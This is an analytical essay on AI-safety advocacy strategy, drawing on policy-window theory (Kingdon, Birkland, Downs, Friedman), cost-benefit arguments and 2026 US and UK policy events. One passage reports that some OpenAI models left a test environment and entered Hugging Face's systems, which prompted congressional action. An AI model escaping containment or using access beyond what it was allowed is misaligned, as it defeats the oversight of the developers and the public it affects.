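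Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent. Teenager Molly Russell died after seeing harmful material on social media, and her father campaigned for change. Parliament eventually imposed broad duties on online platforms, and ministers have since extended the law to cover more harms. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly points to climate campaigners, who helped make a global danger tangible by connecting it with local problems such as traffic pollution.

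The first of three objections to this strategy is that it may produce rules for the wrong problem. An age limit for chatbots protects children but does nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Safety tests before release would also miss such a model. Audits and whistleblower protection could cover it, but only if lawmakers wrote them to do so. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could stall at symbolic measures. According to a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, campaigners against facial recognition won city bans, but these victories stayed local and did not address the larger risks of AI.

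A third objection critics can raise is that the strategy hides the warner's real reason. Suppose an advocate spends two years helping a legislator with a bill on chatbots and children, and the legislator then discovers that her main aim was to slow the development of superintelligence. He may wonder whether she chose her evidence on children to serve that aim, and she would lose his trust. Meyer's work on conflict warnings suggests that the relationship between warner and official matters more than the message, so losing that trust could do much more harm than using a weak slogan.

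None of the message tests measured that loss, so nobody knows how large it is. Some supporters of AI already describe these tests as a search for whatever will turn the public against the technology. If campaigners publish a paper on how to reach people through their fears about jobs, the industry will probably read it.

The objections are much weaker if the advocate is open about both concerns. She can lead with a present harm she really wants to prevent, say that she also fears worse, and ask for a rule that would help with both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to think mentioning extinction would not make listeners care less about the present harm.

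Some campaigns already combine warnings about distant risks with more immediate concerns. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a drive, conducted partly through social media influencers, to persuade a mass audience that superintelligent AI could end human civilisation. An eight-week fellowship for online creators required participants to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, such as the automation of work. Whether this misleads anyone depends on how openly the creators explain who supports them and why.

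### Moving the public and moving officials

Public concern doesn't automatically become policy. A study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent influence on what the government did, while organised interests and wealthy people had much more. Trippenbach and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion from related research that elites decide mostly when the public isn't paying attention, which is why they are trying to make AI a more prominent issue.

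An official also needs different information from a voter. A voter may sign a petition because a message about children upset her, but an official has to know what the government should do, what it would cost and whether she has the authority to do it. The official may also have staff who can read a long argument, so a message that fails in a 15-question survey might succeed in a briefing.

There is some evidence that extinction warnings can work with politicians. ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three on this work, persuaded more than 100 members of Parliament from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures by talking about catastrophic risk. Because there was no comparison group, nobody knows how many members would have signed on if the team had talked about jobs instead. It is also unclear whether those who signed on will vote for a costly law.

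Surveys of officials do not show which arguments persuade them. One asked local policymakers in the United States about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt poorly prepared. The survey measured opinions without comparing the effects of different arguments.

Researchers could test this directly by sending each office in the US Congress one of two briefings, chosen at random, and counting how many offices agreed to a meeting. With 535 offices, they could probably detect a rise in acceptance from 10 to 20 percent, but they would often miss a rise from 10 to 15. State legislatures, which have more than 7,000 members, would allow a more sensitive test. Until someone runs such a test, advocates should be cautious about applying the results of public surveys to a private meeting with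 a minister.

### The cost-benefit case

The researchers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley designed an argument for officials. They claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports the US government spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if only benefits to its own citizens count.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next 100 years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

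1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly, that risk is about 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion people in a world of nine billion, so an American's risk of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley calculate that this is roughly ten times her risk of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of precautions, including vaccine research, better laboratory safety, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 lives on average across 330 million people.

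American agencies already put a price on such benefits. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's estimates for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure. They also assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, discounted at 7 percent a year:

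(181,500 × $7 million) / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost. About 79 percent of the benefit, or $510 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worthwhile even without counting the benefit to future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions cautious. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

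This argument suits an official well because it uses a method that her own economists accept and does not require her to believe that disaster is near. Stating probabilities also partly protects the warner from blame if no disaster comes.

The argument's weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. To break even, the package must reduce the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. If the total risk is 1.85 percent per decade, that means removing about one-thirtieth of it, which seems achievable. If the total is ten times smaller, the package must remove a third, which is much harder to believe. Kapoor and Narayanan would reject the starting figures altogether. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates need only exceed a fairly low threshold, but an official who trusts the superforecasters more than Ord may think they fall below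 it.

The calculation also covers a whole package, so it doesn't prove that each part is worth its cost. Pandemic precautions might justify the total even if some of the AI spending was wasted. The calculation supports spending on safety research and governance, not a halt to AI development, which could cost far more. If a slowdown reduced American output by 1 percent, or about $300 billion a year, the loss would exceed $646 billion in a little over two years, and the slowdown would then have to reduce the risk by more than 0.1 points to be worthwhile.

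### Future generations and national security

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, argue that if extinction would prevent trillions of good lives, even a tiny reduction in the risk could be worth more than anything else a government does. This argument is more ambitious than Shulman and Thornley's, and it better explains why extinction would be worse than a disaster with survivors.

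Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think it is the wrong basis for public policy, because it demands too much. A government that followed it strictly might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies where trained survivors could restart civilisation. Voters would remove that government. Schubert and colleagues' experiments showed that many people also reject longtermism's premise.

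Shulman and Thornley add that governments could get most of the benefit without the longtermist argument, because the most effective precautions are worth buying for the sake of people alive today, and further precautions achieve less. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the first chance would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. Better detection that then halves the second would cut it by only a quarter of a point. This reasoning is sound as long as the affordable measures work. If only an expensive halt to AI development could remove most of the danger, the longtermist argument and concern for people alive today would support very different policies.

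A more familiar argument is that AI threatens national security. For example, terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, or a hostile state might steal a powerful model. Defence and intelligence agencies already have the money and authority to deal with such threats, and their staff spend much of their time on dangers that have not yet occurred. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction had only a modest effect overall, but they appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants, so they might reach people who distrust other arguments for regulation.

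The argument that AI could decide a war can encourage the race that many advocates want to prevent. An official who accepts it may conclude that her country must build the most powerful system first. The argument is therefore more useful for promoting measures against theft and misuse than for promoting limits on what a country's own companies may build.

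## How crises open and close chances for new policy

Officials who find a warning persuasive may still do nothing until a crisis forces them to address it. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for the short period when a stalled proposal can pass. People who warn about AI have had two such windows, one after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and another in September 2026. By early December 2026, the second had led to several strong bills and some voluntary promises from AI companies, but no federal law to control the most powerful models.

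### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon described policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The book draws on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with people in and around the US government who worked on health or transport. Kingdon wanted to know why a subject that specialists had discussed for years would suddenly seem urgent to everyone else.

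Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics form three "streams" that develop separately most of the time. Problems reach officials through disasters, worsening statistics and complaints about existing programmes. Proposals develop among specialists, who revise them for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A new problem or a political change can open a window for new policy, but somebody still has to connect the three streams. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, because they invest time and reputation in getting a proposal adopted. Many of them start with a solution and wait for a problem that it fits.

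Airline deregulation is one of Kingdon's examples. Economists had long argued that the US government should stop setting air fares and let airlines compete. In the mid-1970s inflation made high prices a political issue, Senator Edward Kennedy took up the cause in hearings, and Presidents Ford and Carter both supported it. Congress passed a deregulation law in 1978. Trucking and railways were then easier to deregulate, an effect Kingdon called spillover.

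Suppose that in any year there is a 30 percent chance that officials see a pressing problem, a 50 percent chance that a workable proposal is ready and a 20 percent chance that the political conditions are favourable. If these are independent, all three will occur together in 3 percent of years. Advocates who always have a proposal ready double that to 6 percent, even if they have no influence over disasters or elections.

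Windows also close. People may feel they have dealt with the problem, even if the measure they took was weak. Early efforts may fail, so nobody wants to spend more time on the subject. The alarming event may drop out of the news, or sympathetic officials may leave.

Kingdon's interviews are good evidence that proposals often wait years for a chance to pass, but his model is hard to test, because a researcher can say that the streams joined if a bill passes and that one was missing if it fails. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 311 studies that applied the model and found little consistency in how researchers used its concepts. Critics also doubt that the streams are separate, since a lobby that pays for research on a proposal may also fund election campaigns. The model is more useful for working out what a proposal lacks than for predicting when it will pass.

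### Disasters as focusing events

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied the disasters that bring problems to officials' attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. Such an event affects a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of it at almost the same time. He called these events "potential" because many of them change nothing. Studying only the events that led to new laws would therefore overstate how often focusing events change policy.

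Birkland compared what witnesses told Congress after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers proposed ways to reduce the damage from future ones. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so the discussion was mostly about relief. Birkland saw the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a clear case of a disaster ending a deadlock. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

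A terrible event and a ready proposal are sometimes not enough to change policy. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gun-control campaigners and their opponents had both organised by the time the Senate voted, four months later, on a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers. The bill got 54 votes, six fewer than it needed.

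### Downs's cycle of public attention

The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in what happens after the alarm. In a 1972 article on the environment, *Up and Down with Ecology*, he argued that public attention to many problems goes through five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
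3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest falls as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the danger.
5. Attention moves elsewhere, apart from brief revivals, though agencies and programmes from the second stage often survive.

Downs thought this was most likely when the problem hurts only a minority, when many people, or a few powerful ones, benefit from its causes, and when it isn't exciting enough to stay in the news.

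Pandemic preparedness fits the later stages well. In March 2022, when Covid-19 had killed almost a million Americans, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, but Congress did not provide it.

The environment, Downs's own subject, fits his cycle less well. Concern fell during the 1970s but rose again in the 1980s, and Congress kept passing important laws in between, including the 1980 Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that even a short burst of attention can have lasting effects, because governments create new bodies that keep working on the problem. Downs had acknowledged this possibility, but many advocates who cite him mention only the decline.

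### Friedman's advice and its use for AI

The economist Milton Friedman made a version of this argument for advocates of unpopular ideas in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He claimed that "only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change", and that what people then do depends on the ideas already available. He thought economists like him should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them alive until they became politically possible.

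In *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, JohnofCharleston (2025) applied this to AI. He wrote that congressional staff will meet almost anyone, although newcomers to Washington often assume that getting a meeting is the hard part. The conversation often goes well, and then nothing happens. Staff may agree in principle, but they have too little time to work on a policy that cannot pass, so they wait for a crisis.

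By this account, advocates can do harm by pushing too early. Policymakers don't mind radical ideas, and many have a few of their own. But someone who asks for a radical law without explaining how it could pass seems not to understand policymakers' constraints. They will remain friendly but stop taking that person's suggestions seriously. One reader added that officials are more receptive if advocates say openly that they aim to widen the Overton window, the range of policies politicians can support without seeming extreme.

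JohnofCharleston advises advocates to publish predictions of possible crises, along with proposals for dealing with them. When something close enough happens, they can say they predicted it and present the proposals. He notes that it helps if they did predict it. An advocate who publishes fifty predictions will probably be right about one, so officials should ask to see the ones that failed.

He puts about 90 percent of his confidence in Friedman's model, which seems too much. His main examples, the Patriot Act after September 11, 2001, the bank rescue of 2008 and income support during the Covid pandemic, are all policies that followed a crisis. But the Sandy Hook school shooting did not lead to the federal gun law that campaigners wanted. Congress also deregulated the airlines and funded nanotechnology without a disaster, and a reader pointed out that the second Trump administration had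 made many radical changes with no obvious crisis. Apparently a president with a firm agenda and a loyal party can change policy without a crisis.

### The window after ChatGPT

When ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention in late 2022, groups worried about the most powerful systems saw a policy window and worked hard to use it. They won the Bletchley declaration, two government safety institutes, Biden's executive order and rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, but lost the fight over California's bill SB 1047. In December 2024, Leicht judged that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it".

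In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was weak. ChatGPT had made AI exciting, but no AI system had yet done the kind of damage the proposed rules were meant to prevent.

Leicht also thought that advocates' alliances had hurt their cause. To save the AI Act from failing at the last minute, they joined a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with business and the right. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics present the bill as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. Many opponents kept fighting the bill even after its sponsors made concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time.

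He would have preferred advocates to concentrate on the safety institutes, which met less resistance than binding rules and could build expertise for a later policy window. But he accepted that this approach depends on another one opening. Someone who believed 2023 was the only chance should have asked for even more.

Events in California have since weakened part of his case. In 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower law that requires AI companies to be more open about safety. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025), the law is meant to prevent catastrophic risk, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The veto evidently did not end the debate, and the long fight may have helped legislators find a version that could pass.

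### September 2026 in Congress

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The breach had been public since July, but the rush of calls for action in Congress came after September 8, when Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to warn the public. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

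Members of both parties wanted to respond. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026) reports a similar appeal from Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for September 16. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the breach, but nobody from the leading AI companies.

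They did not agree on what to do:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a House bill requiring a "kill switch" with which people could shut an AI system down.
- Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a kill switch that companies would control instead of the government.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own safety bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
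- Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

The companies were divided too. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, questioned the alarm itself. They suspected that the companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending so much money, and asked why Congress didn't rely on existing laws.

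The idea of a select committee on AI had wider support. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one, Lieu had suggested it privately to House Democratic leaders, and Senator Ben Ray Luján later called for one too, as Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Some members worried that it would take business from their own committees. But Solender found that even the senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea, because the panel's staff could learn about AI so the lawmaker's own staff would not have to. Advocates can therefore win some support for a measure from people who reject the warning behind it.

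Donald Trump replied on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. eNCA reports that he wanted lawmakers to meet the leading AI executives instead. Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators partly addressed the argument about China in a separate appeal, which urged Trump to negotiate common guardrails with Xi Jinping, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

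Congress also had very little time. When it returned on September 14, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut". Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He thought a broader AI law was impossible before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them. By September 29 the bipartisan Senate talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

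The next day a Senate subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had forecast AI progress at OpenAI before he resigned over its conduct. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, used the breach much as JohnofCharleston advises. He recalled predicting one of the trends that now made AI systems harder to monitor, and he had two proposals ready. He called for much more openness, because outside investigators had been allowed to examine only one of several incidents and had only six days at the company. He also proposed reducing the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for this, and suggested that a cut to something like 10 percent would slow the race to automate that research.

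### What had changed by early December

The White House moved faster than Congress, but it asked for promises instead of issuing rules. In late September it reached an accord with six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and on October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to carry it out. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the group. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that it may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, which is close to what critics of the Senate talks had feared. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the task force had told companies to report incidents.

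The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the White House published some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the year each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By the end of January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

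The elections improved the prospects for a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control on January 3, 2027. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the candidates for Senate majority leader for a "day-one plan" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted independent testing, clear rules on companies' responsibility and perhaps a select committee. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

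By December 4 there were three detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
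| Who tests the models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Companies need a licence before release | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting the government limit how fast a company's models improve and requiring human oversight of AI research. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of it would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how quickly AI is advancing.

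Passing any of these bills will still be difficult. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that usually end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes if every senator voted, including at least 11 Republicans, and a two-thirds majority in the House. Trump could change his mind, but in September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

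The accord might even make a law less likely. If the companies hire auditors on time, some members of Congress may feel that somebody has dealt with the problem, one of the ways Kingdon thought a window closes. If the companies miss the deadlines, advocates will have a good argument for making the deadlines compulsory.

### How well the models explain 2026

Kingdon's model fits these months fairly well, though it could have accommodated almost any result. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described rival plans in June. The breach and Coxon's warning then made the problem urgent, but the president and the House leadership were opposed. The politics changed in November, but AI seems to have decided few votes, as Kingdon would expect if politics and problems mostly move separately.

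The breach was an imperfect focusing event. It was sudden and suggested that greater harm was possible, but it had few visible victims. If the breach alone had been enough, Congress might have reacted in July instead of September. Congress may have needed Coxon, an insider who could explain what the breach meant. The summer recess and new revelations in early September could also explain the delay.

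Three months is too short a time to test Downs's cycle. Attention had not collapsed by December, but some of it had moved to other issues. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned inquiries into chips, data centres, surveillance and the government's ties to the industry, as well as into AI companies. In the first week of December, members of Congress questioned the head of Nvidia about chip smuggling to China. Unlike the problems Downs had in mind, AI keeps producing dramatic news, so attention may return more often, though not necessarily to the danger of losing control of AI.

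### Shocks that come late or draw attention to the wrong danger

Some advocates answer doubts about an unpopular proposal by saying that a disaster will soon make it popular. Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that these advocates are relying on a shock that may never help them.

A shock that could prompt new policy may not come in time. Companies' safeguards may stop amateurs from causing small disasters with AI while failing to stop determined groups from causing a large one. The first serious incident could then be too big to serve as a warning. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses might build up through slower hiring, with no single month bad enough to alarm anyone.

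Officials may also fail to connect a disaster with AI. A cyberattack by criminals using AI may look like the work of unusually good hackers until investigators finish their work months later. By then, Congress might have passed new rules for power companies and lost interest. The origin of a pandemic could take even longer to establish. Leicht therefore wants advocates to invest in ways to quickly find out whether AI contributed to a disaster.

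Even a shock that people blame on AI may direct attention to a different danger. A fake video that causes a stock market panic could lead to rules on online platforms. A wave of redundancies would bring in unions and employers, who may distrust the people who now work on catastrophic risk. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because politicians will then take positions they later defend. He recommends forming alliances in advance with groups that work on other harms from AI. This advice is slightly at odds with his complaint about the alliances of 2023 and 2024, although an alliance made in a hurry to save one bill probably does more harm than one that develops over years.

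These doubts can compound. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a serious but survivable shock comes before any irreversible harm, a 60 percent chance that officials then link it to AI in time, and a 50 percent chance that the shock favours the advocate's proposal. The plan then has a 15 percent chance of working. Steady lobbying with a 2 percent chance of success each year would do slightly better over ten years, at about 18 percent. Advocates can do both, unless early lobbying damages the credibility they will need later.

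The events of 2026 partly contradict Leicht. The breach did limited damage, and officials knew from the start that AI was responsible. Yet it came up in the Senate and helped produce bills about the danger that most worried advocates. Leicht was right that a shock does not by itself lead to a law.

### Whichever plan is at hand

In a crisis, officials may choose a proposal because it is ready. Timothy Geithner, who led the New York Federal Reserve in 2008, said of the financial crisis that "plan beats no plan". Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed.

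A crisis can help pass a plan that was already prepared, even if the plan doesn't address what went wrong. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress responded with a law that, among other things, required companies to prove that new drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety. That requirement turned out to be valuable, but a crisis can help a bad proposal in the same way.

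Mistakes made in a hurry can also last. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, before any full investigation of them. It set 16 of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, so that members could reconsider them calmly. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent.

Other groups besides AI safety advocates also have proposals prepared. A reader of JohnofCharleston's essay warned that officials in a crisis should expect many such proposals, from groups that differ widely in honesty and skill at prediction. After a serious AI incident, a company might offer rules that only it could afford to follow, and an intelligence agency might ask for powers it had long wanted.

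### The false warning about Iraq

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows that a crisis can turn a false warning into policy. In January 1998 eighteen foreign-policy advocates, including Donald Rumsfeld, wrote an open letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power. They feared that Iraq would threaten the United States and its allies with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Clinton did not invade, and George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 for a "humble" foreign policy.

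The attacks of September 11 made officials much more afraid of the next surprise, although investigators never found that Iraq had helped with them. Several of the letter's signatories now held senior posts, including Rumsfeld, who was secretary of defence. US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and in October 2002 Congress authorised war by large majorities. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The war killed more than 4,000 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

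The agencies may have been overcorrecting for an earlier mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than analysts had thought, and the agencies did not want to underestimate it again.

Some officials had also lowered their standard of proof. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in late 2001 that even a 1 percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. This rule is a mistake, though people who fear extinction from AI may find it attractive. Treating a 1 percent chance of a loss as a certainty could justify spending up to a hundred times too much to prevent it. The rule also ignores any harm the precaution does.

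A better test of the warning was already under way, as United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles, and their leader said they needed months, not years, to finish. The United States invaded that month. An advocate who thinks a policy window is about to close has a similar motive to resist further checks.

Warnings about AI are harder to check than warnings about hidden weapons, because inspectors cannot observe the behaviour of systems that nobody has built. The three bills of December 2026 would each set up a system for evaluating advanced models, which could give officials more evidence before they took a drastic step. An immediate ban on advanced AI would depend much more on the warning being right, though Congress could lift it if the danger turned out to be small.

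## How proposals and institutions carry a warning to later governments

Officials in a crisis tend to use proposals that are already written, so advocates do much of their work in years when nothing can pass, briefing officials, drafting bills and looking for allies. If a measure passes, it has to outlast the government that adopted it, because a distant risk may take decades to arrive.

### The Center for AI Policy

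Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) in June 2023 to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, the founders wrote that they wanted to get a law passed while the policy window was open and to build a coalition for the future. They also planned to tell policymakers openly that they feared extinction.

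CAIP's staff, which averaged about six people, held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, according to its director, Jason Green-Lowe. CAIP tried to meet with most of the people responsible for AI policy for half an hour about once a quarter. It also ran panels on subjects such as AI and music, which drew staff who did not yet know the group. Green-Lowe was startled by how many of them had never heard that AI might endanger the public on a large scale.

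CAIP also wrote model legislation, a draft bill that legislators can copy or adapt. *Model Legislation* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) introduced the first edition, which combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, liability rules, a new government office and emergency powers. A year later CAIP revised the bill to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republicans. The new version exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Other developers of general-purpose systems would need an independent auditor to confirm that their safeguards were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before allowing a release.

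People drafting a bill have to make decisions they could avoid in a research paper. Congressional staff kept asking which department should run the new office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, already worked on AI, but it does not regulate companies and did not want to start. CAIP decided that Commerce would need a separate regulator. A Senate bill of December 2024 also placed a separate regulator in Commerce, as do the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compared two years later. Commerce is an obvious place for such an office, so the similarity is not evidence that anyone copied CAIP.

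CAIP's clearest results were small. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. It was the only listed endorser of a $5 million plan to help sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers. Green-Lowe thinks that when no advocates endorse a bill like that, Congress concludes experts don't consider the problem important.

In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that CAIP would shut down unless it found more money within 30 days, and it closed that year. It had hired too quickly, and some of its founding team had left early. Many donors also preferred to pay for research, partly because clumsy advocacy can make a subject partisan or lead to a bad law.

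Green-Lowe had expected congressional staff to ask CAIP for advice after a frightening AI incident. One came in the summer of 2026, but CAIP no longer existed. Its bill was still available, but the people who could explain it and adapt it for a committee had left. Suppose a policy window has a 20 percent chance of opening in any year, and a campaign group has a 70 percent chance of surviving each year. The group then has about a 32 percent chance of still existing when the first window opens. If its yearly chance of survival were 90 percent, the chance would be about 64 percent. Steady funding may therefore matter as much to such a group as the quality of its bill.

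### What ControlAI's numbers show

ControlAI, the British group that talks to politicians directly about extinction, began by asking for less than CAIP did. Its statement acknowledges the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes this approach as a way to raise awareness and build a coalition, after which the group could argue for banning superintelligence.

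*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed account of the results. Both writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. By May 2026, 125 British lawmakers had signed the statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the others in devolved legislatures. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting, nearly half signed.

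The group has since expanded abroad. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports personally briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 400 lawmakers have been briefed in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany.

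These figures are good evidence that a few people can get politicians to discuss extinction, but much weaker evidence that policy will change. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. Also, Labour MPs who signed the British statement were only asking the government to do what the party had already promised in its 2024 manifesto.

Fewer politicians have taken more demanding steps. In March 2026, 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters were MPs, so at most around a quarter of those MPs could have co-sponsored it. Others might have joined if asked, but the number of co-sponsors doesn't show how many.

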